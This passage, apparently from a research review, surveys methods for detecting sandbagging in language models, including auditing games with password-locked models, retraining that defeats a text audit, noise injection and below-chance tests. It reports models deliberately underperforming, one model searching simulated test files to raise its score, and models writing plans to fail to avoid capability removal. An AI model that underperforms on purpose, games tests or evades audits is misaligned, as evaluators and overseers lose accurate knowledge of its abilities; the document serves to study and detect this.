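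Both methods can make a model give fluent, confident wrong answers on one topic while it answers normally on others, as a sandbagging model would. The transcript contains no refusal, and a transformation that avoids the suppressed route could restore the correct answers. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning among the ways a developer could cause sandbagging by mistake, but an unintended effect does not meet the stricter definition by van der Weij and co-authors.

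### What the UK institute found in its own test runs

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 2,700 transcripts from tests between January and March 2025 to find out how often these behaviours occur in real evaluations. In these tests, models acted as agents, using tools over many steps on tasks related to cybersecurity and autonomy. A research update edited by Bloom and Cooney describes the review.

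The institute's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the transcripts for strategic underperformance, awareness of being tested, and refusals that might hide underperformance. It scored each transcript three times, and the researchers used the median. They then checked every flagged transcript by hand.

| Behaviour | Flagged by the monitor | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 12 | 0 |
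| Evaluation awareness | 17 | 2 |
| Refusal | 16 | 3 |

The researchers found no evidence of sandbagging and describe the refusals as soft. In one case of evaluation awareness, the model had to create a virtual machine on a cloud service and connect to it. After repeated connection failures, it explored its environment, found the files that simulated the service and realised that it was in a test. It then searched those files for the answer to raise its score, whereas a sandbagging model would underperform on purpose.

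The researchers had first tested the monitor on about 100 transcripts from models they had told to refuse, show awareness or underperform. It caught 84% of the sandbagging. If the real transcripts were a random sample and the monitor caught the same share of sandbagging in them, finding no cases among 2,700 would make a true rate above about 0.13% unlikely.

That limit applies only to sandbagging as open as in the trial, where the models were instructed to leave notes about their strategy. The search could have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it. The researchers thought this unlikely for the models of the time but could not rule it out. The review also covered agent tasks from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about biology questions or later models.

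Refusals were rare in these runs, but that doesn't show they would be rare in other tests, since a classifier that blocks most biology questions would produce far more. The monitor was also unlikely to find shallow unlearning, because a model that gives a wrong answer it learned in training has no strategy to write down.

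## Blind trials and models trained to evade the test

A search of real test runs, like the one by the UK institute, cannot show how much underperformance the searchers missed, because nobody knows how much there was to find. A blind trial avoids this problem because one team prepares some models that underperform and some that don't, and a second team has to tell them apart. Taylor and colleagues ran such a trial, the auditing game mentioned earlier, and the auditors lost. Many of their mistakes came from treating a higher score after a change to the input as a sign of hidden ability.

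### Five models and two rounds

The auditors received five models with scores on up to five tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, expert-level science, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model uses command-line tools to find a hidden string. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. The other three were benign, but the opposing team had given them features likely to look suspicious. The auditors used the small Llama 3.1 8B as their benign reference model.

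In the first round, the auditors had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal states. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They did not learn their results between rounds. To win, they had to give both underperforming models at least a 90% probability of underperforming and each benign model no more than 50%, and support every accusation with evidence that the referee could follow.

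| Model | What it was | Probability of underperformance, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on capture-the-flag puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

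The auditors classified only Oak correctly in the first round. After that round, they reported that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. In the second round, they classified only Cedar and Maple correctly.

Five models are too few to measure an error rate. Tossing a coin for each model would give no more than one right answer about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the auditors exaggerated their probabilities because the rules required such extreme ones. In the second round, the same figure of 49% counted as right for Maple and wrong for Oak.

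The auditors' reasons are more informative than their totals. Even their correct verdict on Oak in the first round rested partly on a mistake. They rightly suspected that it was underperforming on the capture-the-flag puzzles, giving this a 75% probability, but they were more confident (92%) that it was underperforming on the reasoning test, where it was not.

Yew was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing except raise its size to 73 billion parameters. The auditors expected more from a model that large and mistook its ordinary failures for signs of hidden ability. An auditor who judges a topic score against what they expect from a model of that size could make the same error.

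### Prompts that raised the wrong models

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question. The auditors added 16 texts to the standard system prompt, including psalms, orders to answer badly, appeals to try harder and descriptions of famous experts. They reasoned that a psalm should not help an honest model write code, so a rise in score after one would be suspicious.

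But several benign models improved after apparently irrelevant prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew and the reference model. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model's gains were a poor guide to how much another benign model should gain.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues compared the average gains on tests where a model was underperforming with the gains elsewhere, and found no significant difference. They measured each gain with an odds ratio,

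OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₀ is the score before the change and p₁ the score after it. A rise from 40% to 60% has an odds ratio of 2.25. For a model that starts at 71%, the same ratio means a rise to about 85%, which is 14 points instead of 20. An odds ratio is therefore useful when the suspect and control topics start from very different scores, a situation in which the difference in differences can mislead.

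One prompt, which told the models to get every answer wrong, did seem to separate the two groups. It lowered the underperforming models' scores much less than the benign models'. Taylor and colleagues point out that this could be because the underperforming models had fewer correct answers to lose.

Maple's results at tic-tac-toe show how changing the input can add a hint. Maple normally succeeded in 5% of games. When the auditors included a transcript of a successful game in the prompt, it succeeded in 48%, which they took as strong evidence of underperformance. However, the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could succeed by copying the transcript. The transcript also showed it how to use the game's tools correctly.

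The auditors suspected Oak on the capture-the-flag puzzles because its score rose 8 points under a changed prompt. They were right, but the evidence was weak. With only 78 puzzles and so many prompts to try, chance alone could easily produce one rise of that size if each prompt ran only once.

Prompting became useful only when the researchers compared Cedar and Oak with the original model they came from. The underperforming versions generally gained more from prompting than the original did. An outside auditor will rarely have such a comparison, because it requires a model of similar ability that the auditor already knows to be benign.

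### A trigger outside the question

Oak's performance depended on the layout of the prompt. It solved 28% of the capture-the-flag puzzles when the tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces, and 41% when the same descriptions were indented by two.

Paraphrasing or translating a puzzle doesn't change the four-space indentation in the tool descriptions, because the testing software writes those. Oak would probably still underperform, and the auditor would see no recovery. If the auditor changed software between the two runs, the indentation might change too, and the 13-point rise would look like an effect of the translation.

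Oak's score could also rise if the software accepted a mistake Oak often made, which was requesting a tool under the wrong field name. The software rejected these requests, and the team that built Oak noted that accepting them might remove the gap. An auditor should therefore keep everything around the question the same in both forms, including the tools and the program that reads the model's requests.

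The 16 prompts in the main game are only indirect evidence about transformations, which replace a question's original wording. The auditors added each prompt to the standard instructions and left the questions unchanged.

In an earlier trial game with five simpler models, the auditors translated the instructions for the questions into Mandarin, but not the questions themselves, and saw no consistent effect. Taylor and colleagues give no figures for this test, and they did not test encoding or domain reframing in either game.

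A standard request to be "helpful, harmless and honest" reliably restored the programming performance of Tarun, one of the underperforming models in the trial game, and did not affect the original model. The researchers discovered this only after the game. The same prompt raised the science score of Beren, the other underperforming model, by 10 points. That rise was statistically significant, but it did not appear consistently when the auditors repeated the test.

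### Training away refusals

In the second round, the auditors trained the models to stop refusing requests, because earlier studies had restored hidden performance this way. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most declined. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions than the auditors did.

The result makes sense for Cedar. It had learned to give a weaker model's answers, so its errors were ordinary wrong answers, with no refusal to remove. In one reasoning question, it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password, but without it counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8.

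If an auditor trains a model to stop refusing and its score stays low, refusals were probably not the main cause. The model may still have hidden knowledge.

### One correct demonstration

Training on a single worked example was much more effective. For each test, the auditors found a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably solved and the model under investigation reliably failed. They trained the model repeatedly on Claude's solution, tested it at several points during training and kept the best score. The table shows some of the results, including several that the researchers obtained after the game.

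| Model and test | Before | After one demonstration | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab, science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |
| Reference model, reasoning | 61% | 71% | – |

With the demonstration, both underperforming models scored at least as high as they did when unlocked with the password, but three benign models also gained 10 points or more on at least one test. The auditors kept accusing Baobab because its science score rose by 10 points.

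Judging by the published scores, if the auditors had flagged every gain of at least 10 points, they would have caught all four cases in which a password raised a score by that much. They would also have flagged three of the 12 combinations of test and benign model with results, not counting the reference model. Two of these three false alarms were at tic-tac-toe, where a model could copy the winning moves. The rule looks good partly because the threshold was chosen after the results were known, so it would need checking on other models.

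The size of a gain can also mislead. Oak gained 36 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password, so most of the larger gain came from something other than the locked ability. The original Llama model scored 63% on the same puzzles after similar training, almost the same as Oak. The training may also have repaired damage the opposing team caused when it modified Oak.

As with transformations, keeping the best score inflates the gain. The researchers tested each model at six points, including one before any training, so the best score could never be lower than the starting score. If the five later scores each have a random error of about 3 points and the training has no real effect, the best of those five will still be about 3.5 points too high on average.

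The demonstration also had to come from the right test, unless the model underperformed broadly. Cedar did, and training it on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on a puzzle, and it barely improved on the puzzles after training on other tests. They therefore lowered their probability that it was underperforming on the puzzles from 75% to 45% and dropped their suspicion, which had been correct.

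Adding noise to the models' parameters also raised some scores without showing why they had been low. After the game, Taylor and colleagues divided the best score with noise by the score without it. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where Cedar or Oak was underperforming and 1.04 where they performed well. It correlated strongly (0.74) with how far a model scored below the original version, and the correlation was similar with and without the password. The method therefore seems to reveal unused ability whether or not anybody intended to hide it.

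### An audit that failed after two retrainings

The auditing game tested methods against a fixed set of models, but a developer who knows how an audit works can change the model and try again. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models that failed school maths problems when a label in the prompt identified the test as an external audit. Without the label, they could solve many of the same problems.

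Their text audit compared a model's answers with and without the label. It used features such as the length of the answer and the number of hedging phrases, and a classifier tried to tell from them which answers came with the label. They measured its success by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. If s₁ is the classifier's score for a randomly chosen answer with the label and s₀ its score for one without, then

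AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

Four answers with the label and five without make 20 pairs. If the classifier puts 17 pairs in the right order and ties the two answers in two other pairs, each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (17 + 1) / 20 = 0.9. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The first version of the model was easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.978. Almost all of the signal came from the phrase "I think", which appeared in 53 of 60 answers with the label and in none without it. The AUC fell to 0.659 after one retraining and to 0.560 after a second, which counted as no detectable difference in the audit. The model still underperformed when the label was present, scoring 2.5% with it and 42.5% without it.

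Repeating the final training from eight random starting points produced seven models that deliberately underperformed, and the audit detected none of them. It gave the same result for four control models that were not deliberately underperforming. After the retraining, the audit could no longer distinguish a model that was hiding an ability from one that lacked it.

The text audit never checked whether the answers were correct. Comparing scores with and without the label would have revealed a 40-point gap, but in a real audit nobody would know which words to remove. Score comparisons work well when a transformation happens to remove the trigger, but may reveal nothing when the trigger stays in the prompt.

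Soopal and colleagues ran this cycle of retraining against only the text audit, on one small Qwen model, with a single check on a Llama model. They did not retrain against stronger methods such as C³, which they name as a natural next target. The experiment shows that retraining a model can eliminate a high detection rate on that model, but not that every method would fail as easily.

### The same models under two prompts

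Soopal and colleagues also tested several detection methods on eight other models from four families. They had confirmed that the audit label made these models underperform, but when they rechecked with the prompt used for the detection tests, the underperformance had largely disappeared.

| Prompt | Effect of the audit label on maths scores |
|---|---|
| Short request to be a helpful maths assistant | Between a fall of 10.0 points and a rise of 4.5 |
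| The same request, plus instructions to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a set format | Falls of 40.0 to 84.5 points |

Each condition had 200 questions, so chance cannot explain drops of 40 points or more. The label was identical under both prompts, so the ordinary-looking instructions about reasoning and format must have helped trigger the underperformance.

The earlier detection results on these eight models were meaningless because there was little or no underperformance to detect. Anyone who uses a model organism to check a transformation test needs to confirm that the model underperforms on the original form of the test. Otherwise, if its score does not recover, the reason may only be that the starting score was normal.

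A small change of prompt can also mislead an auditor who is testing an ordinary model. Suppose a model scores 10% on the original test and 60% on a paraphrased version, but the auditor also dropped the instruction about answer format from the paraphrased version. Dropping the instruction could account for the entire 50-point rise. To check, the auditor can run the original questions without the instruction and the paraphrased questions with it. If the original questions now score about 60% and the paraphrased ones about 10%, the paraphrasing contributed little to the recovery.

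### How much a missing recovery proves

In each of the main underperforming models in the two studies, the underperformance depends on a condition that transforming the question could easily leave unchanged. For Oak, it is the layout of the tool descriptions, and for the models made by Soopal and colleagues, it is an audit label in the system prompt. Cedar underperforms unless given a password made of special symbols that ordinary text does not contain, so no normal paraphrase or translation would supply it.

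Cedar's performance might still recover under translation or encoding if its imitation of the weaker model does not extend that far. Nobody has reported testing this, but Taylor and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers could. Soopal and colleagues did not test translation or encoding on their models either.

A missing recovery should therefore lower suspicion only as much as the test's record justifies. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is hiding ability. If a transformation produces a recovery in half of the models that are hiding ability and in a tenth of those that aren't, the probability after a recovery is

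(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%.

If performance does not recover, the probability falls to about 12%. Now suppose the trigger usually survives the transformation, so only a tenth of the models hiding ability recover. The other models recover at the same rate, so the probability stays at 20% whether or not performance recovers.

These rates are invented for the example, and nobody has measured the real ones. The ten models in the two auditing games were too few to estimate them, and only one team of auditors took part.

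An auditor can improve the odds of detecting a model trained to evade the test by changing the surrounding text as well as the question, one element at a time. Useful elements to vary include the system prompt, the layout, the tool descriptions and any words that identify the test. These changes will also produce more recoveries in benign models, so the auditor has to run the control topic through every variation too.

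### Password-locked models as stand-ins

In a post about the game, two of the researchers, Taylor and Bloom, argue that their password-locked models could be harder to detect in some ways, and easier to restore in others, than models that underperform for other reasons.

Cedar and Oak learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to work it out in their written reasoning. A model that has to decide for itself when and how to fail might reveal its plan there, which is why Taylor and Bloom suggest that monitoring written reasoning could still catch many current models. But a model with its own goal might also notice attempts to restore its performance and adjust to them, which a fixed trained rule would not do.

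Cedar and Oak may also have had no representation of themselves as underperforming, which would make it useless to ask them about it. Tarun, whose training drew on explicit instructions to underperform, was easier to catch. Some of its programming errors, such as leaving out the last row of a table, looked deliberate. The auditors put the probability that Tarun was underperforming at 91%, compared with only 49% for Beren, which had learned from real errors by weaker models.

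Cedar and Oak came from the same Llama model, so other models might respond differently to these methods. The tests also had clear right answers, and deliberate failure could be harder to recognise in open-ended work such as research. The false positives are more likely to recur in real audits, because benign models will often have abilities that a standard prompt does not bring out.

### Restoring the score or finding the cause

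Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus first on restoring performance, by training a model on correct examples from the same test. For this purpose, it doesn't matter why the score was low. If training raises Baobab's science score from 55% to 65%, an evaluator can record the higher score and plan safeguards for it. Someone trying to detect underperformance would have to decide whether the 10-point gain justified an accusation.

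Using training to restore performance also has limits. It may be impossible to write good example answers for open-ended research, and training on another model's solutions could disrupt how a reasoning model works. Developers could reward good results instead, but only if they can judge the results reliably. A strategic model might perform well when it recognises training and underperform elsewhere, or it could fail so consistently that there are no good answers to reward.

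Small experiments by Soopal and colleagues show how training to restore performance can fail when the examples omit the trigger. They trained an underperforming model on correct maths solutions and then tested it with the audit label in the prompt. Its score fell from 4% to 0% when the training examples omitted the label, and rose from 4% to 24% when they included it. The evidence is thin because each test had 25 questions, so these scores represent one, zero and six correct answers. In a 100-question test on another model, training without the label also failed to restore performance, and the score fell from 4% to 1%.

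This helps explain why a single demonstration worked so well in the auditing game. Cedar and Oak underperformed in the normal test format, so an ordinary demonstration trained them in the condition where they were failing. The models made by Soopal and colleagues already performed well without the label, and training them without it did not remove the underperformance. An auditor trying to restore performance should therefore use examples that match the real test in every detail, including its standard instructions and layout.

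Detection is still necessary because a restored score doesn't show whether to trust the developer's other results or the model's behaviour outside the test. Taylor and colleagues add that evaluators need detection to check that restoration has worked. If training misses the trigger, the score stays low, and an evaluator who relies only on that score will conclude that the model lacks the ability.

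## Separating deliberate underperformance from safeguards and weakness

When a transformation restores a score, the auditor has to find out why the original score was low. The model or its developer may have held the ability back on purpose. A safeguard such as refusal training, a classifier or shallow unlearning may have blocked the answers. Or the model may be weak at the original form of the question. To tell these causes apart, the auditor needs tests whose results would differ depending on the cause.

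### How far a recovery shifts the probabilities

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor initially thinks deliberate underperformance is 2% likely, a safeguard 28% likely and weakness 70% likely. Suppose also that a transformation restores performance in 80% of deliberate underperformance cases, 80% of safeguard cases and 10% of weakness cases.

| Cause | At the start | Chance of a recovery | After a recovery | Chance of a rise without evaluation cues | After both |
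|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | 2% | 0.8 | 5% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Safeguard | 28% | 0.8 | 72% | 0.05 | 46% |
| Weakness | 70% | 0.1 | 23% | 0.05 | 14% |

To update the probabilities, the auditor multiplies each starting figure by the chance of a recovery, which gives 0.016, 0.224 and 0.070. These add up to 0.31, and 0.016 / 0.31 is about 5%.

The recovery makes weakness a much less likely explanation, but it does not help to separate deliberate underperformance from a safeguard, because both produce a recovery equally often. A safeguard is still 14 times as likely as deliberate underperformance, as it was before the test, and more recoveries of the same kind would not change that ratio.

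Next, the auditor removes only the evaluation cues from the original questions, such as a heading that reads "Biology benchmark, item 14". If the score rises again, the probability of deliberate underperformance rises to about 40%, although a safeguard is still slightly more likely. If the score doesn't rise, the probability of deliberate underperformance falls back to about 2%.

The calculation treats the two results as independent evidence. If the first transformation was a casual paraphrase that already removed the evaluation cues, the second result partly repeats the first, so 40% is too high.

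The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability of deliberate underperformance. The same two results give about 6% if that probability is 0.2%, and about 77% if it is 10%. Nobody knows the right figure, but some evidence suggests it is low for current models. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that conceal a goal when they suspect oversight. It put 13 open-weight reasoning models in tests where misbehaving would help them avoid a threat such as being decommissioned. None reliably hid its behaviour. Most either refused out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being tested. The UK institute's review of 2,700 transcripts, described earlier, also found no sandbagging. Neither study tested knowledge of one particular suspect topic.

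### What each cause predicts

| Test | Deliberate underperformance | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard-free version of the model | Score stays low | Score returns to normal | Score stays low |
| Removing only the evaluation cues | Score rises if the model relies on them | Little change | Little change |
| Removing only alarming words | Score rises if the model hides only dangerous abilities | Score rises | Little change |
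| Multiple-choice score | Sometimes below chance | Refusals, or close to chance | At chance or above |
| Pattern within the topic | May fail easy questions and solve harder ones | Failures follow alarming words | Failures follow difficulty |
| Noise added to the parameters | Often raises the score | May raise the score | Usually lowers the score |
| Written reasoning | May mention the test or its consequences | May mention a rule or a risk | Sincere attempts with mistakes |
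| Changed belief about consequences | Score changes | Little change | Little change |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. The last row, for example, applies only if the model itself is acting on a goal, because a developer can build in a fixed rule that operates regardless of consequences.

### Comparing the model with a safeguard-free version

A developer can switch off safety classifiers without changing the model, so any resulting rise in score must come from removing the classifiers or from chance. Refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model's parameters. The developer can supply a version saved before that training, or train the finished model to stop refusing.

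Suppose an auditor gets these scores on the original questions:

| Version | Suspect topic | Control topic |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | 40% | 71% |
| Classifiers off | 48% | 71% |
| Saved before refusal training | 69% | 70% |

The classifiers account for 8 points of the shortfall and later training for another 21. But the model may have learned to underperform on purpose during that later training. The saved version would score normally in that case too, and the auditor might wrongly blame refusal training. Reading the answers helps tell the two apart. Refusal training is a good explanation if the finished model openly declines most of the questions it misses, and a weaker one if it gives fluent wrong answers.

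A version trained to stop refusing has a different drawback, because the extra training can lower its scores, as it did for Taylor and colleagues. Neither kind of version reverses unlearning, so if a developer has used it, the auditor also needs a version from before the unlearning.

The comparison can still change the probabilities a great deal. In the earlier example, suppose the safeguard-free score stays low in 90% of cases of deliberate underperformance, 10% of those involving a safeguard and 95% of those of weakness. A low score would then raise the probability of deliberate underperformance from 40% to about 66%, and a normal score would cut it to about 9%.

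An outside auditor depends on the developer for these versions and may want to check them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared models' answers to 500 selected questions with answers collected earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An auditor could use the same method, with questions that no classifier would block, to check that the "classifiers off" version is the same model as the public one.

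### Varying alarming words and evaluation cues separately

Many test questions on a sensitive topic both contain alarming words and look like part of a test. If a casual rewrite removes both features and the score rises, the auditor can't tell which one mattered. Crossing the two features gives four versions of each question. For the growth problem, they could be:

| | Looks like a test | Looks like an everyday request |
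|---|---|---|
| Alarming word | "Item 14. A culture of 500 infectious bacteria doubles every 3 hours. State the number after 12 hours." | "My 500 infectious bacteria double every 3 hours. How many will I have after 12 hours?" |
| Neutral word | "Item 14. A culture of 500 yeast cells doubles every 3 hours. State the number after 12 hours." | "My 500 yeast cells double every 3 hours. How many will I have after 12 hours?" |

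The answer is 8,000 each time. Different causes should produce different patterns of scores, as in these invented figures:

| Cause | Alarming, test | Alarming, everyday | Neutral, test | Neutral, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard that reacts to alarming words | 40% | 41% | 69% | 70% |
| Model that underperforms on every test | 40% | 70% | 41% | 71% |
| Model that underperforms only on tests of dangerous abilities | 40% | 69% | 68% | 70% |
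| Weakness | 40% | 41% | 40% | 42% |

In the third row, neither feature lowers the score much without the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is

(69 − 40) − (70 − 68) = 27 points.

The interaction is close to zero for the other three causes. Because it is a difference in differences, it is harder to measure than a simple difference. If each score came from a separate set of 200 questions, the margin of error on the 27 points would be about 13 points. Using the same questions in all four versions would usually reduce that margin.

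Sullivan's comparison of formal and casual wording, described earlier, varied only how test-like the questions looked. Also varying whether they contain the alarming words would help to show whether poor performance comes from the model recognising a test or from a safeguard reacting to the topic.

A safeguard can also produce an interaction. For example, if refusal training included exam-style questions about infections, the model might refuse those and answer the everyday versions. The auditor should count refusals separately and, if possible, repeat all four versions on the safeguard-free model. If the interaction remains when there are no refusals or classifiers, a safeguard is a much less likely explanation.

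### Scores below chance

Someone who knows none of the answers on a multiple-choice test should score at about chance. A person who scores significantly worse has usually recognised right answers and avoided them. Clinical psychologists use this principle in symptom validity tests, which can help show whether a patient is faking a problem such as memory loss.

On a 200-question test with four options per question, random guessing yields about 50 correct answers on average and has about a 4% chance of yielding 39 or fewer. A score of 30 would be strong evidence that something is steering the answers away from the correct ones. However, checking for below-chance scores misses many cases of deliberate underperformance, because people who fake poor performance rarely score below chance.

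Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, applied the idea to three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model answered 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so chance accuracy was 10%. One set of instructions asked for normal answers, and another told the models to underperform, as if they were much weaker.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama in law. The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions. Llama's answers did change, but this seems to be because it favoured certain positions. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction raised its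 accuracy by 32.7 points.

When instead told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen fell to 2.4% accuracy in economics, and Phi fell to 3.0% in psychology and economics. Both models could therefore avoid right answers, but they did not do so when told to underperform. Llama stayed at or above chance under either instruction.

The first study left open whether E and F contained the most tempting wrong answers. To test this, Cacioli asked the same 2,000 questions again with the options rotated (*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, 2026). Llama, the only model that meaningfully followed the instruction to underperform, chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after rotation. In the rotated version, it scored 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its overall score under normal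 instructions was 38.0%.

An auditor can measure this kind of clustering with the normalised entropy of the chosen letters,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k,

where pᵢ is the share of answers at position i and k is the number of options. H is 1 if the model uses all the letters equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. With ten options, a model that splits its answers evenly between E and F has an H of about 0.30. Llama's fell from 0.972 under normal instructions to 0.681 when it was told to underperform.

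Other results from the follow-up are less clear. After rotation, Llama repeated the same letter on only 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance. The share of E answers was also much higher than in the first study, which used the same model and questions, so the size of the shift may not be reliable. Cacioli did not establish how often honest models under pressure would show the same clustering, and a more capable model might choose wrong answers by their content and leave no such pattern.

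A below-chance score is strong evidence that the model can identify right answers, but a score above chance does not rule out deliberate underperformance. The auditor should shuffle the options and compare the letters the model chooses on the suspect and control topics. Even a very low score does not prove that the model is underperforming deliberately, because unlearning can also push a score below chance if it trains the model to prefer particular wrong answers.

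### Easy questions failed and hard ones solved

A weak model usually fails hard questions more often than easy ones. A model that chooses which questions to fail may miss easy questions while answering harder ones correctly. Item response theory, a method from human testing, can measure how unusual its pattern of failures is.

Take a test with five easy questions, on each of which a model of this ability has a 90% chance of success, and five hard ones, with a 20% chance each. One model solves all five easy questions and one hard one. Another solves one easy question and all five hard ones. Both score 6 out of 10, but the second pattern is about 1.7 million times less likely than the first. The calculation adds up

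l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the expected chance of success. A *person-fit* statistic compares this sum with its expected value and usual spread.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 harmful requests, counting a refusal as a success. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request, only in one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of normal models.

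At that threshold, the method caught 80% to 100% of the runs in which the extra caution was limited to one category or a trigger, but only 35% of the runs in which models were more cautious on every request. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the latter, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds.

These models were prompted to appear safer than usual, not less knowledgeable, so the detection rates may not apply to a test of biology. A model trained to evade the check could also be harder to catch than one following a prompt. As with consistency checks, most flags would be false alarms if selective underperformance is rare.

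In a knowledge test, a real gap in knowledge can also look like deliberate underperformance. A model trained on little cell biology may fail easy questions on that topic while solving harder ones elsewhere. A classifier that blocks biology questions would produce the same pattern. The auditor should therefore compare easy and hard questions within the suspect topic, since ignorance is a weaker explanation if the model fails the basic questions and solves the advanced ones. If the failed questions share alarming words, a safeguard is the better explanation.

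### Adding noise to the parameters

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for hidden ability by making small random changes to a model's parameters. They reasoned that these changes would usually lower an honest model's score, but might disrupt deliberate underperformance before they destroyed the underlying ability.

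They added a random number to each parameter, increasing the typical size of the noise in 100 small steps, and repeated the whole series five times. They then calculated

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. A value of 1.5 means that the best noisy version scored 50% higher than the original.

| Model and test | How it underperformed | Ratio when honest | Ratio when underperforming |
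|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, school maths | Instruction | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3 medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all models and tests, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest performance and from 1.18 to 10.29 for deliberate underperformance. A simple classifier using only these ratios was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training.

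The ratio of 10.29 for Phi-3 medium is also relevant to the below-chance test. Since no score can exceed 100%, the original score must have been under 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option question. Tice and colleagues had explicitly told the model to answer incorrectly, which may explain why its result differed from those of Cacioli's models. Answers in an invalid format could also have contributed.

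The Mistral Large experiment comes closest of these to strategic underperformance. The instructions asked the model to do its best, but one of the files it opened contained a developer's note saying that the model would not be deployed if it did too well in maths. The model solved 20 of 30 problems. Two versions of it with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning did not mention the incentive. The sample is small, and the researchers made sure that the model read the note.

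Other research casts doubt on the idea that noise should rarely help an honest model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that random changes raised scores by at least a chosen margin more often in larger models. Changes that helped on one task tended to hurt on others, so a rise limited to the suspect topic could easily occur in an honest model. Some of the gains came from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning.

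Picking the best of many noisy versions also inflates the result, as it does with rewordings, so the auditor should test the best version on fresh questions and repeat the procedure for the control topic. The size of the rise also matters. Tice and colleagues found ratios of at most 1.08 in honest versions of their two largest models, but in the auditing game the ratios for underperforming and normal results were much closer together.

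A clear rise in score under noise still wouldn't identify the cause. According to *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), noise also weakens safety training, so the score may rise because the model has stopped refusing.

### What written reasoning can show

A model's written reasoning may show that it is failing on purpose. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) studied this by giving models access to files describing the consequences of a test. A simple warning that high scores would lead to the removal of abilities had little effect. Chaudhary then had another model repeatedly rewrite the warning to make it more persuasive. With the strongest version, GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic score fell from 97.8% to 4.0%.

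Chaudhary examined 2,419 answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B that were wrong under the persuasive warning but right under a control text. In 2,402 of them (99.3%), the reasoning referred to the test or a plan to fail, and the answer became correct when Chaudhary replaced that reasoning with the model's reasoning from the control.

Replacing the reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replacement came from a correct response and probably often contained the solution. A model that simply followed it would be right whatever had caused the earlier mistake. The result does suggest that the final answers depended on the written reasoning. According to the abstract, models underperformed without any sign of awareness in their reasoning, but the detailed results contain only about three such cases.

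A model that states a plan to fail may still answer correctly. On general-knowledge questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in the control, it expressed an intention to fail but still gave the right answer 78% of the time. In one case, it wrote that it would choose B to protect itself and then submitted A, which was correct. An auditor therefore has to check the answers as well as the reasoning.

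All of this evidence comes from older models given prompts designed to provoke deliberate underperformance. If a model detects that someone is reading its reasoning, it might leave out its plan to underperform.

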